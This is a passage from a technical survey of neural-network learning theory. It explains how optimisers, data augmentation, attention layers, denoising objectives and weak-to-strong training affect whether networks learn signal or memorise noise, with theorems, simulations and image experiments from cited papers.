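The same analysis offers an explanation of grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalises. In a run with 5,000 dimensions and 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell early while the test loss stayed near its starting value. After about 80 steps the neuron turned towards v, and the gap between the losses disappeared. This took about 100 steps with 15 examples per dimension and about 300 with 10. It did not happen with 5, which is below the threshold. With 50 examples per dimension, learning was fast and the gap was negligible throughout.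 The delay grows near the threshold because the negative eigenvalue is then barely separated from the rest of the spectrum.

The theorems cover the Hessian after a fixed number of steps. The claim that its negative eigenvalue drives learning over the following log d steps rests on a heuristic argument and on these simulations.

### How the two traditions differ

In the patch model, each input contains the feature as a separate vector. In Gaussian models, the hidden directions cannot be found from the inputs alone, so the network must learn them from the relation between inputs and labels. This allows targets of graded difficulty, from k = 1 upwards, and features that become learnable only after others, neither of which is possible in the patch model. However, features in the patch model can differ in length, frequency and reliability, whereas all directions in a Gaussian input have the same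 length and are always present, so no feature is rare.

Gaussian data also lack the redundant features of multi-view data, so a network that misses a hidden direction makes larger errors on new examples, and on its training examples too unless it memorises them.

The exponent in the growth equation comes from the activation function in the patch model, but in Gaussian models it comes from the lowest Hermite order that the target and the activation share. A ReLU neuron's correlation therefore grows exponentially on a Gaussian target with k = 2, rather than steadily as in the patch model, and a relative lead can widen on a target of higher order.

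The two traditions also cover different amounts of data. With d = 10,000, the usual patch-model condition that d exceed n² allows at most 100 examples, while the Gaussian results start at around 10,000. Patch-model proofs can therefore describe networks that fit every training label by memorising noise. Online SGD on Gaussian data cannot do this because it uses each example only once. Memorisation occurs again when training reuses data, as hidden progress in Dandi and colleagues' analysis and as early overfitting in Montanari and Wang's.

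The scaling laws nevertheless take the same form when the norm of the patch model's signal equals the noise's standard deviation in a single direction. The SNR is then 1/√d, and the threshold n·SNR^q ≈ 1 becomes n ≈ d^(q/2), which is the number of examples that smoothed SGD needs on Gaussian data, with q in place of k. Only the formulas match, because the patch-model theorem does not apply to so many examples. In both cases, the power of d reflects how long training takes to amplify a starting alignment of about 1/√d.

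## How the optimiser changes which directions win

Nearly all the growth rules so far come from gradient descent or its small-batch version. Practitioners often use other update rules, which change how fast each correlation grows. The same network, with the same data and starting weights, can align with the signal under one rule and with noise under another. Researchers have tracked these correlations mainly on synthetic data, and on real images and text they have mostly measured outcomes such as accuracy.

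### Adam and sign gradient descent

The Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. Each step subtracts from the weight the learning rate η times the first average divided by the square root of the second. If a weight's gradient stays constant, this ratio is +1 or −1, whatever the gradient's size. With small steps, the gradient changes little from one step to the next, so Adam behaves much like sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by exactly η in the direction that lowers the loss.

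When a single vector x drives the update, gradient descent raises the correlation with x in proportion to the squared length of x, while sign descent raises it by the learning rate η times the sum of the absolute values of x's coordinates. A signal (1, 0, …, 0) has length 1, and its absolute values sum to 1. A noise vector with 100 non-zero coordinates of standard deviation 0.1 also has a length of about 1, but its absolute values sum to about 8, so its correlation grows about eight times as fast under sign descent.

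Sign descent also removes the signal's advantage of appearing in every example, because a weight that only one example affects moves as far in each step as a weight that all of them affect.

Zou, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization*, turned this into a theorem for a version of the patch model. The signal occupies one coordinate, and each noise vector has s non-zero coordinates of standard deviation σ_p. The activation is max(0, z)^q with q of at least 3. Ignoring constants and logarithms, one step changes the correlations as follows:

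| | Signal correlation c_s rises by | Noise correlation c_n rises by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | η·c_s^(q−1) | η·(sσ_p²/n)·c_n^(q−1) |
| Sign descent | at most η | η·sσ_p |

Both methods fit every training label. Gradient descent reaches a test error near zero, while Adam's test error is at least about one half.

The large error in the theorem depends on both memorised noise and what Zou and colleagues call feature noise, a small multiple −α of the signal in each example's noise patch. For a neuron that has begun to memorise the examples of its own class, the negative gradient on the signal coordinate is proportional to c_s^(q−1) − α·c_n^(q−1). With q = 3 and α = 0.2, this expression turns negative once c_n exceeds about 2.2 times c_s. If both correlations start at 0.02 and η is 0.00005, that happens after about 90 steps in the example above. Each later step lowers the signal correlation,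 until the network associates the signal with the wrong class. Without feature noise, the signal correlation would keep rising slowly, which would probably be enough to classify new inputs, because their noise falls mostly on coordinates that training hardly changed.

Weight decay does not fix this, because it only leads the network to a nearby minimum that relies on the same patterns. Zou and colleagues also prove that when the loss is convex, as it is for a linear model, the loss has a single minimum with weight decay, and both methods reach it. So the gap between the methods depends on the network being nonlinear.

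In a simulation with 200 examples, 1,000 dimensions and 100 non-zero noise coordinates per example, Adam had a test error of 88 per cent and gradient descent had a test error of zero. The proof assumes that no two noise vectors share a non-zero coordinate, which for these numbers would take well over 200 million dimensions. In the simulation, about 20 examples shared each coordinate, so the effect can occur even when this assumption does not hold. The evidence from real images is weaker. It consists of pictures of the first-layer filters of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, which look noisier after training on CIFAR-10 with Adam than with SGD.

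The result also depends on the coordinate system, because rotating the data affects Adam but not gradient descent. If the same signal of length 1 were spread evenly over 100 coordinates, the absolute values of its entries would add up to 10, and its correlation would grow slightly faster than the noise's.

### Batch size and the success of Adam

The theorem covers training on the full data set at every step, but practitioners use small batches. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that using small batches can reverse the outcome on nearly the same data.

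With batches of B examples, one pass through n examples takes n/B steps. The signal coordinate receives a gradient from the data in every step, so its weight moves by η·n/B in one pass. A noise coordinate receives one only in the step whose batch contains its example. In all the other steps, its only gradient comes from weight decay. Adam divides by the size of the gradient, so even a tiny weight decay can move the weight back towards zero by nearly a full step. Weight decay thus erases each noise vector from the weights between its appearances, and the weights' correlation with the noise stays below about ηsσ_p.

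Tang and colleagues prove that Adam's test error is at least about one half when each batch contains a fixed fraction of the data, but close to zero when there are enough batches per pass. AdamW, a variant that applies weight decay separately from the division, does not erase noise in this way, so the signal has to outgrow it. This requires many more batches per pass than sσ_p.

The same mechanism explains why Adam works only with small weight decay. If the decay is stronger than the starting gradient along the signal, it also determines the direction of the signal weight's steps, and training never leaves the starting point. The largest decay that Adam can be used with shrinks as the starting weights get smaller, while AdamW can be used with a constant amount.

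Tests on real images are consistent with both predictions. When Tang and colleagues trained the image classifiers VGG16 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, test error rose sharply beyond a certain batch size with both Adam and AdamW. With batches of 16, Adam's error jumped once weight decay exceeded 0.05, while AdamW's stayed stable up to 0.5. These tests do not show that memorised noise caused the errors, and Tang and colleagues note that some modern image networks do well with large batches.

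How well Adam does in practice also depends on the kind of network. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that SGD did better than Adam on corrupted images with a convolutional network, but worse with a Transformer, the architecture behind language models. They did not use SGD for their language models because it does not train them effectively. Zou and colleagues designed their data to resemble images and left language for later work, so Adam's success on language does not contradict their theorem. However, Han and Huang report a similar theorem for sign descent in a small Transformer.

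### Muon

Muon, a newer optimiser that several developers use to train large language models, treats the weights of a layer as one matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns in perpendicular directions, and each pattern has a strength called its singular value. Muon takes a running average of the gradient, sets all of the average's non-zero singular values to 1 and uses the result as the step. This moves the weights equally far along every direction present in the averaged gradient, whereas sign descent moves each individual weight equally far.

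Ruan and colleagues analyse this in a linear classifier with many classes, arranged in groups of k. For example, the class "beagle" belongs to the group "dog". Each class has an input with two perpendicular parts. The whole group shares one part, of length a, and the other part, of length b, belongs to the class alone, where b is at least as large as a. Training starts from zero weights and uses very small steps without momentum.

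By symmetry, two numbers describe the trained classifier. Let β be the lead of the correct class's score over the other classes in its group, and β + α its lead over the classes in other groups. The update rules then give constant ratios:

α/β = a/b for sign descent

α/β = (√(1 + k·a²/b²) − 1)/k for Muon

With a = b and groups of 100 classes, the ratio is 1 for sign descent and 0.09 for Muon, so the classifier trained with Muon relies far less on the shared parts.

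With 100 such groups and a loss of 0.1, β, the lead over the closest competitor, is 6.9 under sign descent and 10.5 under Muon, so Muon gives the larger margin. Ruan and colleagues prove that when there are many large groups, Muon's margin is larger than sign descent's at every loss, and larger than gradient descent's unless the loss is extremely small. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the methods at equal loss, because Muon separates the groups less thoroughly and so has to separate the classes within a group more to reach the same loss. The model has no noise and no hidden neurons, so the theorem does not show whether Muon memorises noise.

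The experiments test settings that the theorem does not cover. On ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, networks trained with Muon had the highest average accuracy, although a ResNet-18 trained with SGD did slightly better on blurred and digitally distorted images. Muon also matched or beat Adam and SGD in eight tests in which a linear classifier reused a network's features for a new image task.

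Ruan and colleagues measured how many directions a layer uses by computing its effective rank, which equals r if the layer's activity is spread evenly over r directions. Averaged over the 12 layers of an image Transformer, the effective rank was 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. For a GPT-2 language model, it was 16.0 for Muon and 11.1 for Adam.

Using more directions is not always an advantage. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares networks trained on images that contain both a digit, which determines the correct label, and a misleading pixel feature. The network trained with Muon began to use the pixel feature earlier than the one trained with gradient descent, and ended up relying on it more. The paper concludes that neither optimiser is always better at avoiding misleading features, because the outcome also depends on the data.

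### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) computes two gradients per step. It uses the first to move the weights a distance τ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then computes the second there and uses it to update the original weights. The usual explanation for why SAM generalises well is that it finds flat minima. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, point out that the theory behind this explanation requires a smooth loss, which ReLU networks do not have. They give a different explanation using the patch model.

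Suppose a neuron is active on the noise vector ξ_i of an example whose label matches the neuron's sign. Gradient descent would raise the neuron's correlation with ξ_i, so the uphill move lowers it. With m neurons of each sign, batches of B examples and noise of length σ_p√d, the correlation drops by about τσ_p√d/√(mB), ignoring constants. The theorem sets τ so that this drop is of order √m. The correlation starts well below 1, so it is negative at the perturbed weights. The ReLU then has zero slope, and the step adds nothing along ξ_i.

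The uphill move cannot switch off the signal in this way, because a neuron that is inactive on +μ is active on −μ, and both push it in the same direction. Chen and colleagues prove that during SAM training the noise coefficients stay below a constant while the signal coefficients grow to constant size. The network then trains with ordinary SGD until it fits the data, and its test error comes close to the fraction of flipped labels.

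For this, SAM needs the signal's length to be only slightly larger than σ_p, up to logarithmic factors, whereas SGD needs a length of about σ_p·(d/n)^(1/4). With n = 100 examples and σ_p = 1, the SGD threshold rises from about 3 at d = 10,000 to about 32 at d = 100 million, while SAM's hardly changes. In simulations with 20 examples and up to 20,000 dimensions, SAM reached low test error over a wider range of signal lengths than gradient descent. Raising gradient descent's learning rate to 0.1 or 1 narrowed the gap but did not close it.

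On real images the gains were much smaller. Chen and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of random noise added to the images:

| Variance of the added noise | SGD accuracy, % | SAM accuracy, % | Share of SGD's errors that SAM removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.69 | 97.19 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 95.87 | 96.57 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 92.40 | 93.37 | 13% |
| 1 | 79.50 | 80.37 | 4% |

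As the noise increased, SAM's gain rose only from 0.5 to about 0.9 percentage points, and the share of errors it removed fell at the highest noise level. One would expect a clearer increase if SAM helped mainly by preventing noise memorisation.

Another test supports the claim that SAM has its effect early in training. A ResNet-50 reached 76.4 per cent on ImageNet without SAM. With τ = 0.02, it reached 77.1 per cent when SAM began a tenth of the way through training and 76.6 per cent when it began nine tenths of the way through. With τ = 0.05, SAM did not improve the result at any starting point.

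### Large learning rates

Large steps can make a network learn a feature that small steps leave at its starting level. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, study data with a weak signal v in every example and a perpendicular signal u, at least ten times as long, in most of them. The network uses the activation max(0, z)² and the squared loss. Let r = 1 − y·f(x) be the remaining error on an example that contains both signals. One step on this example changes a neuron's correlations with the two signals by

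c_u → c_u·(1 + 2η‖u‖²·r/m)

c_v → c_v·(1 + 2η‖v‖²·r/m)

With a small learning rate, gradient starvation leaves v unlearned, because c_u grows until r is close to zero.

With a large enough learning rate, c_u overshoots and the output oscillates around the label, so r alternates in sign. If c_u rises by 25 per cent in one step and falls by 20 per cent in the next, it returns to where it started, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, but the average push is +2.5 per cent per step. If v is a fifth as long as u, it receives a twenty-fifth of this push, or 0.1 per cent per step, and c_v doubles about every 700 steps.

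Lu and colleagues prove that the network eventually learns v this way, but they assume the oscillation instead of deriving it. Specifically, they assume that the output always misses its target by at least a constant between 0.2 and 0.8 on every example with the strong signal.

They tested the prediction with 16 training examples, two of which lacked the strong signal. Test accuracy over five runs was 99.4 per cent with a learning rate of 1.2 and 93.75 per cent with 0.1. The lower figure corresponds to 10 errors among 160 test inputs. Twenty of those inputs lacked the strong signal, and guessing on them would produce 10 errors on average. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.75 also had an oscillating training loss and reached clearly higher test accuracy than with 0.01. This shows that large steps help a real network, but it does not show that they help by making the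 network learn weak features.

### Label-noise gradient descent

Random errors in the labels can also limit memorisation if they change at every step. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* analyses a method that flips each training label with probability p, independently at each step. The analysis uses the patch model with activation max(0, z)².

Suppose the network has begun to memorise the noise vector ξ_i, which gives example i a margin z. A step then multiplies the neuron's correlation with ξ_i by

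1 + κ/(1 + e^z) if the label is kept

1 − κ/(1 + e^(−z)) if the label is flipped

where κ = 2ησ_p²d/(nm). Flips are rare, but each one causes a large change because the example already has a large margin for the original label. On average, the changes balance when z = log((1 − p)/p), which is about 2.2 for p = 0.1. Memorisation therefore stalls at a constant level.

The theorem covers signal-to-noise ratios up to order 1/√n, where ordinary gradient descent memorises the noise. It also requires d to be at least of order n² and the flip probability to lie between about 1/√(mn) and a small constant, ignoring logarithms. Without the flips, gradient descent reaches any chosen training loss, but its test error is at least 0.24. With them, the training loss stays at a constant level, but the test error falls to at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) for a constant C. Unlike the theorem for SAM, this one sets no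 minimum length for the signal. The method also needs only one gradient per step, unlike SAM.

According to the proof, the signal grows exponentially while the noise stays level, but this is hard to reconcile with the update rules. The same random factor multiplies example i's pushes on the signal and on ξ_i, so when its pushes on the noise cancel on average, its pushes on the signal nearly cancel too. The signal still gains slightly, as it does with large learning rates, because a correlation that rises and falls by random percentages stays level only if the average push is slightly positive, and the signal accumulates this surplus. But the surplus is proportional to the learning rate, so it is negligible at the rates the theorem allows. In the main simulation, these would be about 0.002 or less, ignoring logarithms, whereas the simulation used 0.5.

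In that simulation, with 200 examples in 2,000 dimensions and p = 0.1, the training loss with label flips stayed around 0.5 while test accuracy steadily improved. In further runs, gradient descent with label flips reached perfect test accuracy over a wider range of SNRs and sample sizes than gradient descent without them. The researchers also trained a VGG-16 on part of CIFAR-10, adding noise to the fine detail of the images. Label flips improved test accuracy at every noise level, and the gain grew with the noise, as the theory predicts.

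### Momentum and data augmentation

Momentum replaces the gradient in each step with a running average of past gradients. Jelassi and Li (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Momentum Improves Generalization in Deep Learning*, study examples that contain the same feature at different strengths. Gradient descent quickly fits the examples in which the feature is strong, their loss derivatives shrink, and the network then memorises the noise in the remaining examples. With momentum, the earlier gradients along the feature continue to affect the weights, so the network also learns to use the feature where it is weak. Jelassi and Li prove that the network trained with momentum generalises better than one trained with gradient descent from similar starting weights.

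Data augmentation changes the training data instead of the update rule, but it can also help neglected features grow. Mixup trains on weighted averages of two examples and of their labels. Zou and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* that it lets a network learn rare features that ordinary training misses. Averaging can put a rare and a common feature in the same patch, where the same activation slope multiplies both features' contributions to the gradient. A neuron activated by the common feature is then also pushed along the rare one. Most of the benefit arises early in training, so they propose stopping mixup before the end, which their experiments support.

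Cutout blanks out a region of each image, while CutMix replaces the region with a piece of another image and mixes the labels in proportion. When cutout removes a patch of strong noise, the network can't use that patch to fit the example, so the gradient along weaker features is preserved. *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) proves that cutout lets a two-layer network learn rarer features than ordinary training does, and that CutMix lets it learn rarer ones still. With CutMix, the network learns all features and noise vectors about equally, however rare or strong they are.

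## Larger networks and real data

Most of the results so far describe networks with one trained layer of neurons that learn artificial data. Large models have many layers, including attention layers, and are often trained on tasks other than classification. Theorists have extended the signal-noise analysis to simplified versions of these cases. Researchers have also tested some of the predictions on images, usually with artificial noise added.

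### Attention

A Transformer processes an input as a list of vectors called tokens, which for an image can be its patches. In an attention layer, each token l gives every token a a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights p_la that add up to 1 for each l. Each score is the inner product of a query, which one weight matrix computes from token l, and a key, which another computes from token a. A third matrix, the value matrix, and a fixed output layer together act as a single vector u. For M tokens, the network computes

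f(X) = (1/M) Σ_l Σ_a p_la · (u·x_a)

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, analysed how gradient descent trains all three matrices. In their data, one token is the signal, μ₊ or μ₋ depending on the label, and the rest are noise. One noise token is 5√M times as strong as the other noise tokens.

The vector u acts like the weight vector of a neuron without an activation function. While attention is spread evenly, about n/2 examples push u along each signal, and a single example pushes it along each noise vector. Its correlations with the signals and the noise vectors therefore grow steadily in a fixed ratio, as in a ReLU network with fixed output weights.

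Training the attention weights makes this ratio widen. If the score of token a rises slightly, the average that the layer computes for token l changes in proportion to

p_la · (u·x_a − the attention-weighted average of u·x over all tokens)

Once u responds more strongly to the signal than to the noise, gradient descent raises the signal's score and lowers the scores of the noise tokens. The signal then gets more attention, so u learns it faster. Jiang and colleagues prove that in this phase the ratio of attention on noise to attention on the signal falls at least as fast as 1/t², where t is the number of steps. If u learns the noise first, the same feedback favours the noise.

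If n·SNR² is above a constant, the network fits the training data and its test loss is close to zero. If n·SNR² is below a smaller constant, the network still fits the training data, but its test loss stays at a constant level. With all constants set to 1, an SNR of 0.1 requires about 100 examples, compared with about 1,000 for the convolutional network with q = 3. The ReLU network can need less signal than either. With 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, an SNR of about 0.032 is enough for it.

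In a simulation with 16 tokens, 1,024 dimensions and 2 to 20 examples, the boundary between low and high test loss closely followed the curve n·SNR² = 1,000. The constant is large mainly because the SNR includes only the weaker noise tokens, while one strong noise token has 20 times their standard deviation. When attention is spread evenly, the correlations with the signal and with the strong noise token grow equally fast at n·SNR² = 800, which is close to the observed boundary.

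The proof's constants would require n·SNR² to exceed about six million for 16 tokens. For 100 examples, an SNR of 0.1 and a target training loss of 0.1, the proof requires an input dimension of at least 10¹⁶, ignoring constants and logarithms. Jiang and colleagues say that relying on one dominant noise token is a limitation of their work.

### Sign descent in an attention layer

Practitioners usually train Transformers with Adam, which sign descent approximates. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent*, followed an attention layer through sign-descent training on data like those of Zou and colleagues, with the signal in one coordinate and the noise spread over many. The correlations go through four stages, which the simulation shows clearly:

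- In the first two steps, the value weights begin to memorise the noise. Their correlation with each noise vector, multiplied by the label, becomes positive and then grows by the same amount at every step.
- By step 10, the query and key weights of each neuron agree in sign on each noise vector. Of 2,000 pairs of neuron and example, 965 had opposite signs at the start and only 33 did at step 10.
- By step 40, the noise has determined how the queries and keys respond to the signal. The memorised noise already gives the right label on the training examples, so attending to it lowers the loss. Each neuron's response to the signal therefore takes whichever sign moves attention from the signal to the noise.
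- After that, the noise token's attention to the signal falls exponentially. The signal token's attention to itself stays near one half for longer and then also vanishes.

The training loss falls quickly because every step adds about the same amount to each margin. Reducing the loss tenfold takes a fixed number of extra steps, whereas gradient descent typically needs about ten times as many steps in total. But the test loss stays constant. Li and colleagues point out that the error rate depends on the initialisation scale.

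This theorem does not show that sign descent behaves differently from gradient descent. It assumes that the noise vector is at least of order n² times as long as the signal, or 10,000 times for 100 examples. At that ratio n·SNR² is at most about 10⁻⁶, so by the condition of Jiang and colleagues, gradient descent should memorise the noise too.

In experiments on handwritten digits with added noise, Li and colleagues found that gradient descent generalised better than sign descent at every noise level they tried. Adam also did worse than gradient descent under noisy conditions. On synthetic data, Adam went through similar stages to sign descent, except that the query weights did not undergo one late change of sign. Li and colleagues suspect that momentum is responsible for this difference.

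### Denoising instead of classifying

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, which lets it generate new ones. Training mixes an image x₀ with fresh random noise ε to give αx₀ + βε, and the network has to predict ε from this mixture. *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares this objective with classification in a version of the patch model where the two classes have perpendicular signals. The noise patch ξ is part of the image x₀ and is separate from the added noise ε.

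The classifier uses the activation z² and fixed output weights. The denoising network uses the same activation, but each neuron multiplies the result by its own weight vector w, so its output is proportional to (w·x)²·w.

For the classifier, the growth equation with q = 2 applies, and each correlation grows exponentially. To see what changes under denoising, consider how well one neuron's output matches ε, which is measured by their inner product. For an image patch x₀ this is proportional to

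(αw·x₀ + βw·ε)² · (w·ε)

Averaging over ε removes every term with an odd power of ε and leaves 2αβ·‖w‖²·(w·x₀). This term is linear in w·x₀, so its gradient pushes the neuron along x₀ with a strength that does not depend on the current correlation. Early in training ‖w‖² stays close to its starting value, so both correlations grow by constant amounts. The growth equation has q = 1 here, even though the activation squares its input.

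In one step, the correlation with a signal rises about n·SNR²/2 times as much as the correlation with a noise patch. Suppose this factor is 2 and both correlations start at 0.001. In the classifier, the noise correlation is only about 0.03 when the signal correlation reaches 1. In the denoising network, the signal correlation rises only twice as much as the noise correlation.

The objectives also differ in when learning stops. A classifier stops learning from an example once any pattern gives that example a large margin. The denoising loss sums the errors over all patches, so predicting ε well on the signal patch does not reduce the error on the noise patch.

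Han and colleagues prove that training a denoising network can reach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, at which the ratio of signal to noise correlations is of order n·SNR². The classifier instead learns almost only the signal when n·SNR² is above a constant, and almost only the noise when it is below a smaller constant. Han and colleagues call the denoising network's learning "balanced", but that description fits only when n·SNR² is near 1. At 0.01, the signal correlation would be about a hundredth of the noise correlation.

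The difference between denoising and classification depends partly on the activation function. The ReLU classifier of Kou and colleagues also keeps a ratio of order n·SNR². Denoising therefore removes an amplification that the squared activation would otherwise cause, and the difference from a ReLU classifier would be smaller.

In simulations with 30 images in 1,000 dimensions, noise quickly dominated what the classifier learned when n·SNR² was 0.75, and the signal did when it was 6.75. The denoising network learned both in each case. Its correlations with them first grew linearly, as predicted, then grew exponentially while the loss fell, and levelled off at a ratio of the predicted order. The theorem requires a dimension of order n⁷m⁵ for m neurons, which would be about 7 × 10¹⁶ for the simulated network.

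### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Burns and colleagues (2024) trained strong language models such as GPT-4 on labels from weaker models such as a fine-tuned GPT-2. The strong student models consistently became more accurate than their weak teachers, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reproduces this effect in the patch model, with a linear teacher and a two-layer ReLU student.

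Each input has two signal patches and one noise patch. An easy signal is always the same vector μ_y for label y. A hard signal is either ν_y or −ν_y, chosen at random. Some inputs contain only easy signals, some contain only hard ones, and some contain one of each.

A linear model cannot use a hard signal, because a weight vector that has a positive dot product with ν_y has a negative one with −ν_y. The teacher therefore classifies inputs with an easy signal almost perfectly and does no better than chance on the rest. A ReLU network can use different neurons for ν_y and −ν_y, so some setting of the student's weights makes no errors.

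The student can learn the hard signals because the teacher correctly labels inputs that contain both kinds of signal. Suppose that, of 1,000 training inputs, 300 contain one signal of each kind and another 300 contain two hard signals. The teacher mislabels about half of the inputs with two hard signals, so their pushes along the hard signals roughly cancel. The net push along the hard signals therefore comes from the 300 mixed inputs.

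The threshold has the same form as for a ReLU network trained on true labels, but with the effective number of examples reduced. If p_b is the share of mixed inputs, the pushes along the hard signals add up to about n·p_b·‖ν‖² instead of n·‖ν‖². The student therefore learns the hard signals when

n·p_b²·‖ν‖⁴ > σ_p⁴·d

up to constants. Above this threshold, Oh and colleagues prove that the student fits all of the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, and still classifies new inputs almost perfectly. Below a similar threshold, its error is at least 0.12 times the share of inputs with only hard signals. Both results assume that data are scarce enough for noise memorisation to dominate the margins.

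With much more data, the student learns the signals before it memorises noise. Oh and colleagues prove that at some early step the student predicts the true label of every training example, even where the teacher was wrong. In their simulations, further training then lowered its test accuracy. They do not prove this, but attribute it to the growing weight of the mislabelled examples, which also makes ReLU networks fit randomly flipped labels late in training. In the example with 1,000 inputs, 600 hard signals have correct labels and 300 have wrong ones, so the student starts to unlearn the hard signals once mislabelled examples have, on average, more than twice the weight of correctly labelled ones.

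The simulation used 2,000 dimensions, and the teacher reached 85.1 per cent accuracy. The ratio of the two sides of the inequality above was about 0.5 for 75 examples and 13.5 for 2,000. With 75 examples the student fitted the teacher's labels but was no better than the teacher, and with 2,000 it surpassed the teacher. With 20,000 it was nearly perfect early on and then got worse. For these data, the theorem's scarce-data condition allows at most about 114 examples, and fewer once a logarithm and a constant are included, so the run with 2,000 examples showed benign overfitting with more data than the proof covers.

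### Features built layer by layer

These extensions all assume that a feature is a fixed direction in the input, so they do not explain how a deep network builds a feature from simpler ones. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a simplified form of training in which each layer finishes learning before the next begins.

Let z be the output of the layers trained so far, and let

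Ĉ = (1/n) Σ_i y_i z_i z_iᵀ

If the starting weights are very small, and much smaller in later layers than in earlier ones, a neuron in the next layer changes at first by approximately

Δw ≈ η·(c₀·û + c₁·Ĉw)

where û is the average of y_i z_i, and c₀ and c₁ are random numbers that depend on the neuron's starting output weight. The first term pushes the neuron along the direction that correlates linearly with the label. The second makes its correlation with each eigenvector of Ĉ grow or shrink exponentially, at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue. This is the growth equation with q = 2, applied to directions in the current representation instead of the input. Since c₁ can have either sign, the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues come to dominate the layer.

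The method, Neural LoFi, computes these eigenvectors directly. The leading eigenvector is the unit vector v for which the squared response (v·z)² correlates most strongly with the label, positively or negatively. Neural LoFi keeps the leading eigenvectors, passes the components of z along them through a layer of random neurons, and repeats the procedure on the result.

With finite data, the measured correlation of every candidate direction contains a random error. For n examples and a representation with D effective dimensions, this error scales roughly as √(D/n). A feature becomes learnable when its true correlation exceeds the largest of these errors. All else being equal, a feature with half the correlation needs four times as many examples.

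Depth helps when each layer makes the next feature easier to detect. In one example, the input has d independent Gaussian coordinates, about √d hidden variables are each a quadratic function of the input, and the label is the tanh of a quadratic function of those variables. Ignoring constants, a fixed kernel needs about d⁴ examples to beat guessing, which is 10⁸ in 100 dimensions. Neural LoFi needs about d^2.5, or 10⁵, because after it has found the ten hidden variables, the remaining problem has only ten dimensions. In simulations with 80 to 140 dimensions, the prediction error fell and the overlap with the hidden variables rose when the number of examples reached about the predicted scale.

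The approximation holds only early in each layer's training and uses only second-order correlations with the label. It also doesn't let later layers correct earlier ones, and Dandi and colleagues suggest studying this correction in future work.

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, keep all layers training together but remove the activation functions and study only one gradient step. In an infinitely wide network, let K be the matrix of inner products between the training inputs, divided by the input dimension D, and let y be the list of labels. The step changes the corresponding matrix for layer ℓ from K to

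K + (η²·d_ℓ/n²)·K y yᵀ K, where d_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6

The added part has a single direction, which depends on the labels. Its size grows with depth because d_ℓ increases from 1 in the first layer to 5 in the second and 385 in the tenth.

To test whether the new features help, they fitted a ridge regression (a linear fit with a penalty on large weights) to them. Its predictions equal those of a ridge regression on the original inputs, multiplied by a constant of at least 1. This scaling partly undoes the shrinkage caused by the penalty but also amplifies errors from label noise.

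Bhandarkar and Hanin then asked for which data this trade is worthwhile. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if their one strong direction is unrelated to the target, no step size beats the best ridge regression on the original inputs. Learned features can help when the inputs vary much more along one direction than along the others and that direction also predicts the target. For example, suppose n/D = 0.2 and the inputs have 21 times as much variance along that direction as along any other. Learned features then provably beat ridge regression when the target's squared alignment with the direction is between 0.09 and 0.58 times the variance of the label noise.

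### How much features change and how useful they are

In that linear network, the representation can change a great deal without improving predictions. Göring, London and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* that this is a more general problem for feature-learning theory, because current definitions of feature learning measure how much the features change and capture little about how good they are. They measure quality by the feature learning gap, the test error of the fixed kernel at initialisation minus that of the trained network.

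Their experiments trained networks on true labels and on randomly shuffled ones. A network cannot generalise from shuffled labels, so a good measure of feature quality should distinguish the two cases. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and fully connected networks on staircase functions. They tested three kinds of measure:

- The change in the network's kernel K(x, x′) during training was about the same for true and shuffled labels on CIFAR-10. On staircase functions, it was larger for true labels once there were about 3,000 examples. But multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference, although the test error hardly changed.
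- The number of patterns in the last hidden layer that account for 95 per cent of the output was also similar for true and shuffled labels on both tasks.
- Feature dimensionality, which measures how far a weight vector has a direction to itself, gave mixed results. In the first layer, with 20,000 examples, a few directions stood out only for true labels. In the last layer, the network with shuffled labels had the more concentrated pattern, even though its test loss was 6.4 and that of the other network was 2 × 10⁻⁷.

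The evidence from CIFAR-10 is weaker than that from the staircase functions, because the kernel did about as well as the network up to roughly 10,000 examples, leaving little feature quality to detect at those sizes. On staircase functions, the network's error was orders of magnitude smaller than the kernel's, and the measures still mostly failed to reflect this.

Signal-noise theory predicts much of this result. When labels are shuffled, a signal agrees with the label only half the time, so the average push along it is zero. The pushes along individual noise vectors stay just as strong, because each one still helps fit its own example's label, whether or not that label is correct. A network can therefore move its weights a long way under either set of labels. Only the separate coefficients for signal and noise show whether it has learned anything useful, and none of the three measures separates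 them.

This reply works only when the signal is known. Feature dimensionality has the same problem, as Göring and colleagues note, because we generally do not know which input features matter. Bhandarkar and Hanin's conditions avoid the problem by describing the data, but they cover only one training step of a linear network. The feature learning gap can be computed without knowing the signal, but it compares only errors, so it cannot show which directions a network has learned.

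### Correlations and thresholds on images

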